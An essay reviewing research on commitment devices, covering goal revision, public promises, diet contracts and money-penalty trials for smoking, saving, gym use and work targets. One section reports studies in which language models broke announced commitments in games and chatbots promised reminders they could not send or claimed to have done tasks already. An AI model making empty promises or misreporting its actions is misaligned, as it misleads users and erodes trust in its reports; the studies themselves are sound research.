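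In practice, a goal seems to keep some influence after a person revises it. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024), in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, paid men to count zeros in tables online, a task chosen for its tedium. Some set a goal five days ahead and others just before starting. The early goals were higher, and participants who had the chance to revise them lowered them, on average, to about the level that others set at the last minute. Yet those who set an early goal, revised it and then received reminders of the revised goal did more work than those who set only a late one. But the evidence is mixed, because an early goal without an explicit revision had no statistically significant effect.

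### Ropes or resolve

If people can hold themselves to rules and goals without outside help, a rational agent may not need commitment devices. Elster denies this because he thinks nobody can choose against their own preference. According to Verbeek, Elster's insistence on external constraints rests on a definition of preference in which someone prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when offered both. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view of precommitment as a cold decision that prevents hot ones later.

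Verbeek replies, following the economist Amartya Sen, that preferring differs from choosing. He treats a preference as a judgement about which option is better, and people usually act on such judgements but need not. Elster's definition also can't settle how often resolutions work, which is a factual question. If Ulysses decides to go home and then walks past the bar, the definition implies that he preferred home as he passed, but it leaves open whether his decision caused that preference.

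Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, the best-known defenders of resolute choice, argue that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well an agent does with it overall. A resolute agent does well on this measure because she gets the benefits of her plan without needing a commitment device. The hard test for this view is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, and you may not arrange any outside incentive to drink. If the rules allowed it, you could use Pruss's one-way power to make not drinking worse than a day's illness, and you would then sincerely intend to drink. McClennen and Gauthier think a rational person can form the intention without such help, and should then drink.

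Many people find drinking the toxin absurd, since by the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking only causes illness. A person can benefit from being someone who would drink, even though drinking itself is pointless. The encyclopedia notes that philosophers widely agree about resisting ordinary temptations but not about the toxin.

Verbeek's own defence avoids the toxin puzzle because it rests on Ulysses's doubts about his later judgement. Verbeek takes up a comparison by Govert den Hartogh, in which Ulysses treats his earlier decision much as a patient treats a doctor's orders. The patient follows the orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, but stops if they are obviously wrong or if the patient learns something important. The comparison explains why a plan has authority and why that authority can end.

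Critics object that Ulysses would be creating a reason just by deciding. Verbeek answers that we sometimes do this. Suppose a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, and decides to flip a coin, with heads for Peter and tails for Jane. If the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, but only because of her decision. The example is persuasive, but Peter and Jane both have a claim on their mother, and it is less clear that a person who makes a resolution alone owes anything to anyone.

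Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman suggest that planning may matter less than either side supposes. Someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo has to stop in time to write it, but no particular second is the right one, and she doesn't need to have planned when to stop. That seems a fair account of what rationality requires, but it offers little help to someone who reliably fails to stop.

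On either view, a person who expects to reason badly has good reason to want causal measures that bind him, if they are not too burdensome. Verbeek says that a person should take such measures if he expects to be unable to act on his best reasons or on his earlier decision. The two sides disagree about an agent who will reason well but from different preferences.

### Avoiding the penalty without carrying out the plan

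Even if the writer cannot cancel the penalty, she may find a way to avoid it without doing what she planned. If the easiest way of appearing to succeed is as bad for her as a penalty of g, then the actual penalty, p, affects her choice only as much as a penalty of min(p, k, g) would. Raising p above g leads to more pretence but no more work.

The simplest way to dodge the penalty is to set an easy goal. With 50 dollars at stake, the writer might promise one page when she could manage ten. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study by Gonzalez and others which found that tying self-set goals to bonuses can backfire, because people who dislike losses may set lower goals. *Overconfidence and Goal-Setting* (Rezaei, Sonnabend and Westbrock, 2025) suggests that many people instead set overambitious goals to protect a flattering picture of themselves. In a field experiment with first-year undergraduates,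 the researchers tested a financial reward for reaching the goal, which was meant to make a modest, realistic goal more appealing. The same financial stake might therefore lead one person to set a realistic goal and another to set one that is too easy.

She can also redefine success later. Theobald et al. (2021) followed students who set themselves daily goals for online study, and checked the results against computer logs. Students who missed a goal generally lowered the next day's, and lowered it more the further they had fallen short. Those who felt angrier and less proud after failing lowered their goals less, which fits the idea that feeling bad about failure helps enforce a goal. But lowering a goal is often sensible. Theobald et al. (2025) count adjusting goals to feedback as a key skill for academic success, and cite evidence that sticking to unrealistic goals can harm performance.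 Whether a revision is an evasion probably depends on when she makes it. A target she lowers on Sunday, after a bad week, deserves more trust than one she lowers on Wednesday because she hasn't written anything yet.

An agent can easily misreport when the enforcer relies on what she tells him. The writer can tell her friend that the draft is done, though she would be lying and he might ask to see it. She can also lie to herself. Bénabou and Tirole discuss people who keep a diary of their own behaviour, and ask why anyone would record a lapse she would rather forget. In their model she doesn't have to, because she writes an entry only on days when she kept her rule and later treats a blank page as a lapse. This works as long as inventing a convincing false entry takes more effort than it is worth. The diary is less reliable the more she wants to think well of herself.

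The later self can still avoid the penalty without lying, by meeting the literal target but not its purpose. Someone who has staked money on losing five kilos can stop drinking water the day before the weigh-in, and a writer who owes her friend ten pages can send him ten bad ones. Padding would be harder if the friend read the pages and judged whether they amount to a draft, but this would take time and some skill, and the two might disagree about his judgment.

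## Public commitment: other people as the enforcers

The writer could also tell people her plan, with no money at stake. Suppose that on Monday evening she tells the eight members of her writing group that she will finish the draft by Friday. Nobody can fine her if she doesn't, but she now has more reason to finish. Someone may ask on Wednesday how the draft is going, and if she misses the deadline, the others may trust her word less and she may have to see herself as someone who doesn't do what she says she will.

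This arrangement is harder to cancel than her promise to one friend, because calling eight people to ask to be let off would itself be a nuisance and an embarrassment. Its weakness is that the penalty may never come, because the group never agreed to enforce anything.

### What the audience must know, remember and care about

A loss of reputation asks the most of an audience. A member of the group will think less of the writer only if he heard the announcement, still remembers it on Friday, finds out whether she finished, and minds that she didn't. If each of these has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all four happen only 41% of the time. Suppose that losing his good opinion would be as bad for her as losing 50 dollars. When she decides whether to write, the threat is then worth about 20. In the earlier example of noisy choice, that would raise her chance of finishing from 88% to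 about 95%, against 99% for a certain penalty of 50. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that she judges his memory correctly.)

She can improve these odds by making a specific promise and choosing her listeners. The group can check a promise of "thirty pages by Friday" but not "I'll do my best." *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) cites research on accountability showing that the audience's competence and power matter, as does whether the person expects to have to explain herself.

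The group will probably forgive a late draft if her child falls ill, though kind people accept poor excuses too.

Checking on a writer before her Friday deadline requires someone to remember on Wednesday, while she still has time to write. That person doesn't have to think less of her for the check to work. The question works partly as a reminder, and having to answer "I haven't started" is unpleasant immediately, so she is less likely to discount it than the embarrassment of missing the deadline on Friday.

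Of the penalties for breaking a public commitment, having to see oneself as unreliable requires the least from other people, who only need to have heard the commitment. Gollwitzer and colleagues summarise an account in which a public statement commits someone to a view of herself, such as "I am a productive person", and she then tries to act consistently with it. They cite evidence that people with a stronger need for consistency respond more to public commitments. This penalty is close to the private guilt discussed earlier, but a statement that others heard is probably harder to reinterpret later as a vague hope.

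### Weight-loss contracts

Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour only modestly, so an enforcer could add a good deal. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that changed intentions by a medium-to-large amount and behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations.

The best-organised evidence on commitments with no money at stake comes from dieting. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults* (Coupe, Peters and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten controlled studies with 1,320 participants. Of those whose sex was recorded, 86% were women. In each study, people committed to a diet, exercise or a target weight, usually in a written contract. The review excluded contracts with money attached and required that another person witness the commitment.

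In the three randomised trials that could be pooled, with 409 participants in total, people who signed contracts lost 1.5 kg more within six months than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.4). In two trials with 302 participants, the difference after a year was 1.7 kg, but the interval ran from almost zero to 3.4 kg.

The promise may not explain the whole 1.5 kg. The comparison groups had received little or nothing, while those who signed contracts also got goals, feedback, social support and instructions to monitor themselves, any of which might have produced the weight loss.

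Only two of the ten studies compared the same programme with and without a commitment, and their results differ. In one, from 1980, the two groups lost 4.5% and 3.7% of their weight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other, by Nyer and Dellande, followed 211 women in India through a 16-week programme, and some of them agreed to have their commitments made public. At six months the public group scored 89% on reaching their goals and the control group 81%. Coupe and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the share of women who reached their goal and in another as the share of the goal that they reached. Keeping the commitments public for 16 weeks instead of three added about eight points at six months, as one would expect if a public commitment works only while its audience remembers it.

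Coupe and colleagues concluded that public commitments seemed to work best, but they relied mainly on this one study, which they rated at high risk of bias for blinding and missing data. Nyer and Dellande also excluded women who did not want publicity, so the result applies only to people willing to accept it.

The other studies give some hints about who makes a good enforcer. One reported that people lost weight faster when friends, relatives or peers co-signed their contracts, though it gave no figures. Husbands were less useful in a study of 36 women. After a year, women whose husbands stayed away and whose counsellor signed the contract had lost 3.7 kg, those whose husbands signed had lost 2.4 kg, and those whose husbands came along without signing had lost 1.1 kg. With about a dozen women in each group, I would not read much into the exact order.

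Continuing contact may matter more than the signature. In another study, people with an exercise contract lost 3.7 kg if they also attended a group and 2.1 kg if they had little contact with anyone. A year after the start, long after the meetings had ended, the losses were 2.0 and 1.9 kg respectively. This fits the idea that being checked on accounts for much of the effect, although a group also offers advice and company.

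Contracts seemed to change what people ate but not how much they exercised. In the largest trial, participants with contracts reported cutting 274 kilocalories a day, versus 69 in the comparison group. Two trials that measured activity with pedometers or accelerometers found no increase.

### Public goals in other settings

Dieting may be unusual, but Coupe and colleagues also describe a review by Epton and colleagues of goal setting across all kinds of behaviour. Goals worked better when people set them publicly. Adding a private commitment to a goal went with worse results than the goal alone, and adding a behavioural contract made no difference. If those comparisons are sound, it helps to have other people know about a goal, but not to make the commitment more formal. However, Epton and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between the studies, and those with public goals may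 have had different participants, tasks or support.

A meta-analysis by Harkin and colleagues (2016) found that monitoring progress helps people reach their goals, and helps more when they report the results or make them public. The journalist Bronner likewise reports in *Should you tell people about your goals, or keep them a secret?* that researchers favour telling the right people and sharing progress. These findings give the writer a reason to send the group a page count every evening, which would also make up for their poor memories.

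A randomised experiment had less encouraging results for announcing the goal itself. In *Gender Differences in Private and Public Goal Setting*, Brandts, El Baroudi and colleagues (2021) gave students 15 minutes to solve as many small problems as they could. For each problem, students had to find the largest number in each of two grids of a hundred numbers and add the two together. Some students set no goal, some set a private one, and some set a goal that would appear on a shared screen at the end. Everyone's name and score appeared on the screen, so the private and public groups differed only in whether others would see the goal.

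Students aimed significantly higher when the goal was public, but men scored the same as they did with private goals and women scored significantly lower. Women reached 67% of their private goals and 43% of their public ones, while men reached 57% and 39%.

The task was short, unpaid and probably unimportant to the students. They had no time to forget a goal or put the work off, so the experiment provides little evidence about reminders or about a week of temptation. It does test whether the prospect of publicly missing a target makes people try harder, and it showed no such effect.

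The higher goals suggest a problem that money stakes don't have in the same form. An ambitious promise can bring approval at once, while the embarrassment of failing comes later. Suppose the writer would gain 3 from the group's admiration if she promised a whole book, and would lose 5 from embarrassment when she failed. With β = 0.5, the promise looks worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to her on Monday evening, although on the long-run view it leaves her worse off by 2. Present bias may therefore lead a person to promise too much, just as it later leads her to do too little.

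### When being noticed reduces effort

Approval in advance may also make people less motivated to do the work. Gollwitzer and colleagues studied intentions that serve an identity, such as a law student's intention to read law periodicals to become a lawyer. In three small experiments, students did less to carry out such intentions when someone else had taken notice of them.

In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them or said that the page had been included by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions were not read reported acting on each one for an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for students whose intentions were read.

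The second experiment measured behaviour directly. Thirty law students who intended to make the best use of their educational opportunities had about 45 minutes to work on criminal cases, and could stop early. Students worked for 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their stated intention, and for 45.7 minutes if the experimenter had not.

In the third, psychology students could watch up to 40 minutes of a recorded therapy session. Among those strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists, being noticed cut viewing time from 39 minutes to 28. Among the less committed, it changed viewing time by 13 seconds.

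The proposed explanation is self-completion theory, which Wicklund and Gollwitzer set out in 1982. Someone who wants to be a lawyer, a scientist or a good parent collects signs of being one, which include doing the work but also titles, tools and other people's recognition. If others recognise her intention, she feels she is already partway to the identity, and the work becomes less necessary. A fourth experiment, with 24 law students, tested whether recognition produces that feeling. Students who had read their career intentions aloud to a small group felt more like a jurist afterwards than students who had rated landscape pictures instead. On a scale of five pictures of a judge in increasing sizes, the first group averaged 4.2 and the second 3.1.

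Recognition reduces the benefit of carrying out the plan. In the earlier example, the writing session cost 6 and brought a later benefit of 10, so with β at 0.5 it needed an immediate penalty of 1. Suppose that 3 of the 10 was the satisfaction of feeling like a real writer, and that the group's admiration on Monday has already supplied it. The remaining benefit is 7, which she counts as 3.5, so the penalty must now be 2.5. The announcement helps only if it threatens her with a penalty of more than 2.5, which is the original 1 plus the 1.5 that the announcement added.

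In these experiments, an experimenter glanced at a form, and in the second and third experiments then offered what looked like an unrelated task. The students had no apparent reason to expect anyone to compare their work with what they had written, so the audience posed almost no threat. Because the students were recognized without being held accountable, the findings are compatible with accountability working well. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear if people announced specific standards that an audience could check, or made a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", but they did not test either.

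The evidence is also thin. The comparison among strongly committed students, which shows by far the largest effect, involved only 13 people, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Glessmer (2025), in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, looked for follow-up work and found only indirect evidence and no clear answer. Sciara and colleagues found that medical and law students with strong but unfinished career ambitions post many symbols of the profession on Instagram, which fits the theory but does not show that they study less. Lalot and colleagues found that a green self-image no longer predicted further green intentions among people who had already done a lot for the environment and believed that most others shared their values.

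Replication rates for published findings give some idea of how much to trust a finding that hasn't been replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that, by the median of thirteen measures, about half of the original results held up. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. I think being noticed may well harm people pursuing an identity, but probably less than the 2009 figures imply.

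### Agents with no reputation at stake

Because people always have reputations, it is hard to study what an announcement does when no reputation is at stake. This is easier with language models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games with groups of three to five players. Each model was told what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and then chose its action privately. Each game lasted one round, the announcements did not directly affect the payout, and the instructions were to maximise the payout.

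The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small open model, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same choices, which means the announcements were not the models' own plans. They covered every possible announcement, including foolish ones. In one fishing game, if the three players take more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The model has announced two fish and the others four each. If it keeps its word, the lake collapses. If it takes one fish instead, everyone gains, but this counts as breaking its promise.

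Models departed from their commitments 73% of the time when they could raise their own payout without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

The researchers paired each possible announcement with each situation, so a model that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six. That averages 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The overall average was lower, at 56.6%, so the assigned announcements seem to have had some influence, though not much.

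Shi and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. In about half of them, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any departure. The share that never mentioned it was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the prompt asked for brief reasoning, the announcement may have influenced some decisions even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

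In some cases the reasoning explicitly mentioned enforcement. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take zero fish and then took five, reasoning that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

If an agent cares only about its payout, an announcement that changes no payouts gives it no reason to choose differently. The study does not show how well a penalty would work, because no model faced one. Other players also could not remember a broken promise and respond to it, because there was no second round.

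The penalty would have to exceed what a player gains by breaking its commitment. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens, and whatever the players contribute grows by half and is shared equally. With three players, each token contributed returns half a token to its owner, so a model that announced five and contributes none gains 2.5 tokens, and the fine would have to be slightly more than that. With five players, the fine would have to exceed 3.5 tokens.

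The silence about announcements suggests that such a fine should be written into the rules of the game. A model that works through the payouts would probably include it there, but might never include a cost that depends on recalling its commitment. Shi and colleagues propose testing penalties for inconsistency, repeated games and announcements that the models make themselves. The results so far show that an announcement alone binds these models weakly, but not what would bind them better.

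### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

A penalty also works only if the agent can do what it promised. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" even though they run only in response to a user's message. Such a chatbot cannot send a reminder on its own, so the promise is empty from the start.

Four open models of modest size answered 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help. When the models had no tools and no information about their own setup, 45.9% of the replies failed. In 37.2%, the model promised something it couldn't do, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done it already. In a separate run, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies, although it also graded the answers. The grading tended to be too harsh, but even after discounting every such error, at least 31.5%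 of the smaller models' replies failed.

A penalty for not sending the reminder would be useless here, because the chatbot cannot avoid failing. A cost could help only if it fell on making the promise, since that is a choice the chatbot does make. Tang and colleagues tested no penalties, but they did try three ways of discouraging empty promises:

| Measure | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Wrongly declined requests, with a scheduler |
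|---|---|---|---|
| State what the system can do after replying | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules against unsupported promises | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

(The figures are changes in percentage points for the four smaller models. Before any measure, 45.9% of replies failed without tools and 14.8% with a scheduler, which lets the chatbot arrange to act later.)

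When the models had a scheduler, the rules against unsupported promises also made them refuse more often to set reminders that they could have set. Checking individual replies caused fewer of these refusals because it left sound promises alone. A penalty might have the same side effect, since people who fear the embarrassment of failing may stop announcing plans that they would have carried out.

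Even with a scheduler, the models sometimes promised a reminder and never scheduled it. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, excluding replies in which the model was still asking for details such as the time. A penalty could in principle correct this, since the models were able to keep these promises. But scheduling the reminder at once is a better safeguard, because the reminder then doesn't depend on a later decision. None of the three measures made the models schedule reminders at once more often. The rewriting reduced the number of unsupported promises only by withdrawing them.

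## What trials of self-imposed money penalties found

People who stake money on a plan change their behaviour on average. In many trials, however, more than half of those who accept a stake lose it, so an arrangement can help the group as a whole even though most of its users lose money. Researchers have therefore studied how well people choose their own penalties.

### Average effects

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes one of the best-known trials, which recruited 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account that took deposits but allowed no withdrawals for six months, after which the smoker took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who passed got the money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. The 83 people who accepted had deposited about 550 pesos (11 dollars) on average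 by the end, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

People who accept such an account probably want to quit more than those who refuse it, so the researchers compared everyone who was offered one with everyone who wasn't. In a surprise test a year after the offer, the pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher in the group offered the account, depending on how the researchers counted people they could not test. Between 9% and 15% of the other group passed.

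I would not put much weight on the exact size of this effect. An increase of 3.4 points among 781 people means about 27 extra quitters, yet only 21 account holders passed the later test. Some of the difference must therefore be due to chance or to people who turned the account down but quit anyway because of the offer. The trial also cannot separate the money from the weekly visits of a deposit collector, which most of the smokers were offered along with the account. (Karlan was president of stickK and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as both disclosed.)

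John's *When Commitment Fails* tested penalties for not saving, also in the Philippines, with 913 people from low-income areas. Half could open an account that committed them to a deposit every week or two, with a penalty for defaulting that they chose themselves, usually about a day's wage. Another quarter could open an account that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest got neither offer. By the dates people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average, the offer of the penalty account had raised bank savings by 429 pesos per person, after subtracting penalties, and the offer of the withdrawal-restricted account had raised them by 148 pesos.

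*Appointments*, a 2021 working paper by Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, later published as *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), compared a money stake with an ordinary appointment. The researchers recruited 1,232 men at bars in Zomba, Malawi, where HIV tests are free and require no appointment. Some could stake $1.38, most of a day's average income, on going to a clinic. This offer raised the testing rate by 8 percentage points, from 11%. Offering an appointment instead raised it by 16 points, and offering both raised it by 18.

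In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan followed 102 data-entry workers in India for eight months. The workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target. Reaching it brought no bonus, but missing it halved their piece rate for the whole day. Being able to set a target raised output by 2% on average, which implies an increase of about 6% when workers did set one. An 18% rise in the piece rate would have been needed to match that 6% increase.

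### Who lost their stakes

After a programme of payments for using the gym had ended, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) offered employees of a large American company a contract that let them stake money on never going 14 days without a visit. Those who did staked 58 dollars on average. The table shows how many people accepted the penalty in each trial and how many of them incurred it. The gym figures come from John's review of earlier trials.

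| Trial | What people had to do | Accepted the penalty | Incurred it after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and colleagues | Stop smoking | 11% | 66% |
| *When Commitment Fails* | Make regular deposits | 27% | 55% |
| Derksen and colleagues | Go for an HIV test | About 50% | 59% |
| Royer and colleagues | Visit the gym at least every two weeks | 12% | 37% |
| Kaur and colleagues | Reach a daily target they had set | 36% of the time | 2.6% of the time |

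In the savings trial, only about one in eight people who could open the deposit account completed a savings plan. Most of the average gain presumably came from those who did.

Most savers either completed their plan or stopped at once, and more than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened. If bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job, were the main cause, defaults would probably have been spread across the savings period. The early defaults fit John's suggestion that many savers had set their penalties too low.

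A failed attempt can still do some good, so losing the stake does not prove that someone was worse off. Several smokers who failed the test said that they had spent less on cigarettes. But there is little sign that failing prepared them to succeed later. Of the 54 who failed at six months, only seven passed at twelve months. Even among the 29 who passed the first test, 15 failed the second.

The data-entry workers stand out because they combined a large penalty with modest targets. Missing a target cost them almost half a day's earnings, but Kaur and colleagues estimate that the workers would have reached the same targets about 91% of the time without the penalty. The penalty seems to have kept them from slacking on the other days, and may have made them work faster early on in case the computer network slowed down later. When the researchers imposed targets instead, workers missed them 9%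 to 14% of the time. The harder imposed targets raised output, but none significantly raised earnings.

### Gym members who accepted opposite contracts

When people accept a penalty that can't earn them extra money, economists usually infer that they want to bind themselves. Carrera and colleagues tested this inference with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked each member to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if the member visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment makes sense only as a way to get oneself to exercise, and 49% chose it.

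The researchers also asked members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited 11 times or fewer, and 31% chose the conditional payment. Some people may exercise too much and want to cut down. But 43% of those who took the contract for more visits also took the one for fewer, and nobody has a good reason to commit to both. The results were similar when the threshold was 8 or 16 visits.

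Carrera and colleagues tested several possible explanations for why members accepted the contract for fewer visits. Members who expected to go often thought they would probably meet the condition for more visits and probably not the one for fewer, so they had not confused the two. The "fewer" contract was not taken mainly by people who rarely went anyway, since members who expected to exceed its limit by two or even four visits were almost as likely to accept it. Excluding everyone who failed a check on attention or comprehension only reduced acceptance from 31% to 30%.

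### How noisy valuation produces this pattern

Carrera and colleagues favour the explanation that people make random errors in judging what a contract is worth to them. These errors can make contracts look popular even if they aren't biased towards accepting. Suppose that only 5% of people would benefit from a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people accept correctly and 9.5% accept by mistake, so 14% accept in total, almost three times as many as should.

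Random error also explains why the same people accept both contracts. Suppose each contract is worth −$10 to everybody, because it will probably cost them more than the change in their exercise is worth. Under the noisy-choice formula given earlier, someone with λ = 0.5 accepts such a contract less than 1% of the time, while a noisier chooser with λ = 0.1 accepts it 27% of the time. Someone who has accepted one bad contract is therefore probably a noisy chooser, and so more likely to accept the other.

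Another example with invented numbers comes close to the actual results. Half of the members are so noisy that they accept any contract with a probability of two-thirds, whether it is for more visits or fewer. The other half choose carefully, and a third of them accept the contract for more visits while none accept the one for fewer.

| | Example | Trial, 12-visit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the contract for more visits | 50% | 49% |
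| Accept the contract for fewer visits | 33% | 31% |
| Accept "fewer", among those who accept "more" | 44% | 43% |
| Accept "more", among those who accept "fewer" | 67% | 67% |

In this example, two-thirds of the people who take the contract for more visits would have taken almost any contract. Other mixtures of people could also fit the figures. A habit of saying yes to researchers would have the same effect as noise, and Carrera and colleagues allow for both.

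### Learning about one's own inconsistency

Members overestimated how often they would exercise. Without any payment, they expected to visit 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. In the later stages of the trial, the researchers showed a random half of the members a graph of their own past visits, asked them to estimate their weekly average from it, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week.

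This information made members' forecasts more realistic and lowered the share who accepted contracts for more visits from about 52% to about 44%. If the contracts had been a good remedy for present bias, people who became more aware of their bias should have wanted them more.

The members were still interested in changing their behaviour. Carrera and colleagues measured this interest separately by asking how much members would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about eight dollars. If she would pay more than that, she must value the push to exercise as well as the money. On average, members valued each additional visit that a reward would produce at $1.78 beyond the reward itself. The information made the contracts less popular but roughly tripled the premium that members placed on this push.

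The two results are consistent. A member who realises that she tends to overestimate her attendance has more reason to want help, but she also sees that she could easily fall short of 12 visits and lose 80 dollars. If this lowers the contract's value to her from −10 to −15 dollars, and her λ is 0.1, her chance of accepting it falls from 27% to 18%.

### Whether the contracts made people better off

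To measure the effect of the contract for 12 visits, Carrera and colleagues gave it to some members at random, whether or not they had wanted it. Members who had wanted it made 3.5 more visits than they would have without it, and those who had not wanted it made 4.0 more. But 35% of the members who had wanted it missed the target and lost the money.

The researchers weighed the extra exercise against the lost money by estimating a model of present bias from members' forecasts, their actual visits and what they would pay for rewards. The average member had a β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84, and valued the later health benefit of a visit at $9.66. The model implies that accepting the 12-visit contract left a person $18.69 worse off on average, by her own long-run standards. In the model, people who accept the contract miss the target about a quarter of the time and lose about $21 on average,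 while their extra exercise is worth only about $2.50 after subtracting the effort.

Whoever offers the contract keeps the forfeited money. If we include this gain, offering the contract produced a small benefit of $1.21 per member. That may matter to a government or an employer, but it doesn't reassure someone deciding whether to bind herself.

These estimates use members' own beliefs about the benefits of exercise, so they understate the contract's value if exercise is better for members than they think. But the model predicts that takers made about 2.5 extra visits each, so each extra visit would have to be worth about $7.60 more than they believed for the average taker to break even.

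The results come from one gym and one kind of contract, and Carrera and colleagues do not rule out that other contracts would do better. People might also judge larger stakes more carefully. But nearly half the members had advanced degrees, and almost all members answered basic questions about percentages correctly, so I see no reason to think they were unusually bad at evaluating a contract.

### When the faulty judgement also chooses the penalty

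Someone who needs a penalty because she judges badly must use the same judgement to choose the penalty. How serious this is depends on what is wrong with her judgement. Present bias is the easiest case, because a person who sets a penalty a week ahead, and knows how biased she will be when the time comes, can choose it well. Setting the penalty early doesn't help with overconfidence or random error, which affect the choice of penalty as much as the choice it is meant to correct.

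Penalty contracts can attract the wrong people, as the savings trial shows. John measured both how inconsistent people were and how aware they seemed to be of temptation. Among equally inconsistent people, those who were more aware were less likely to open the deposit account, but those who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less. In the gym trial, people who took the 12-visit contract had an estimated β of 0.50, only slightly below the average of 0.55, so the contract did little to select the people who needed it most.

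The smokers who accepted the deposit account seem to have been partly confident and partly self-aware. Before hearing about the account, 74% of them had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned it down. Those who accepted were also more likely to say they avoided places that made them want to smoke.

People can take some precautions against choosing badly.

**Smaller stakes** limit what a bad choice can cost. The smokers' account limited losses in this way, because the stake grew only if the client kept making deposits. Clients who failed the test lost 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had put 1,080 pesos at risk. However, a smoker whose resolve was weakening could also keep the penalty small by depositing nothing. Small stakes don't prevent failure either, as the men in Malawi risked only $1.38 and most lost it.

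Branch and Mosenkis, in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, consider the opposite remedy, a minimum penalty large enough to work. They object that some people will fail anyway and lose more, and that people might need the money in an emergency. A designer would also have to know a lot about the users to set the right minimum.

The data-entry trial is the best evidence for easier targets. Branch and Mosenkis think it suggests that commitments may be better at maintaining a standard than at pushing people to achieve more. The gym results only partly support easier targets. The 8-visit contract cost those who took it $7.91 on average, much less than the 12-visit contract, but the 16-visit contract also cost less than the 12-visit one, at $10.51. An easy target also leaves less room for improvement.

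The data-entry workers spent two days working under targets the researchers set before they set any of their own. They then made a new choice each time the option came up, so a mistake could cost them at most half a day's pay. Many experimented at first.

The workers' choices improved with experience. All of them were paid weekly, and their output rose by about 8% over the pay week, as one would expect if they found it harder to work for a distant reward. Kaur and colleagues used the size of this rise to gauge how much trouble each worker had with self-control. After two months, workers with a large rise were 20 percentage points more likely to choose targets than those with a small one. For workers with an above-average rise, setting a target increased output by about 28%.

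This is the most encouraging result in these trials, because it suggests people can learn whether a penalty suits them. But to learn this, they need to repeat a task often and get quick feedback on how they did, and someone who tries to quit smoking every few years does neither.

A person with no time to experiment can look at what she has done before. But in the first stage of the gym trial, seeing a graph of past visits did not change members' forecasts. It did so only in the later version, when members also had to estimate their average and learned how wrong others had been. Anyone considering a contract would probably benefit from asking how often people like her keep it, as well as how determined she feels.

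Providers could also refuse people who seem likely to fail. Branch and Mosenkis point out that this is paternalistic and requires providers to predict people's behaviour better than those people can. They report that measures such as risk aversion and financial literacy did not predict who would default in the savings trial. John's measure of self-awareness did predict default, but a provider would have to assess it in each applicant.

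The Malawi trial suggests that an appointment, which combines a date, a reminder and someone who expects you, can do more than a money stake. Two-thirds of the men who could make an appointment did so, and none of them risked any money. Part of the effect came from a phone call two days beforehand. But of the men who got tested after this call, 67% came on the day of their appointment. If the call had worked only as a reminder, their visits would have been spread over the days after it.

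Derksen and colleagues think that many men felt obliged to turn up because the clinic staff were expecting them, which would make the appointment a soft penalty. Appointments helped most among men who had asked for a money stake but not received one, which supports this view. The researchers could not measure how ashamed men felt if they missed an appointment, so appointments may have had an unmeasured downside. Appointments cost $2.69 per additional man tested, compared with $3.01 for the money stakes, or $19.61 if we include the stakes that men lost.

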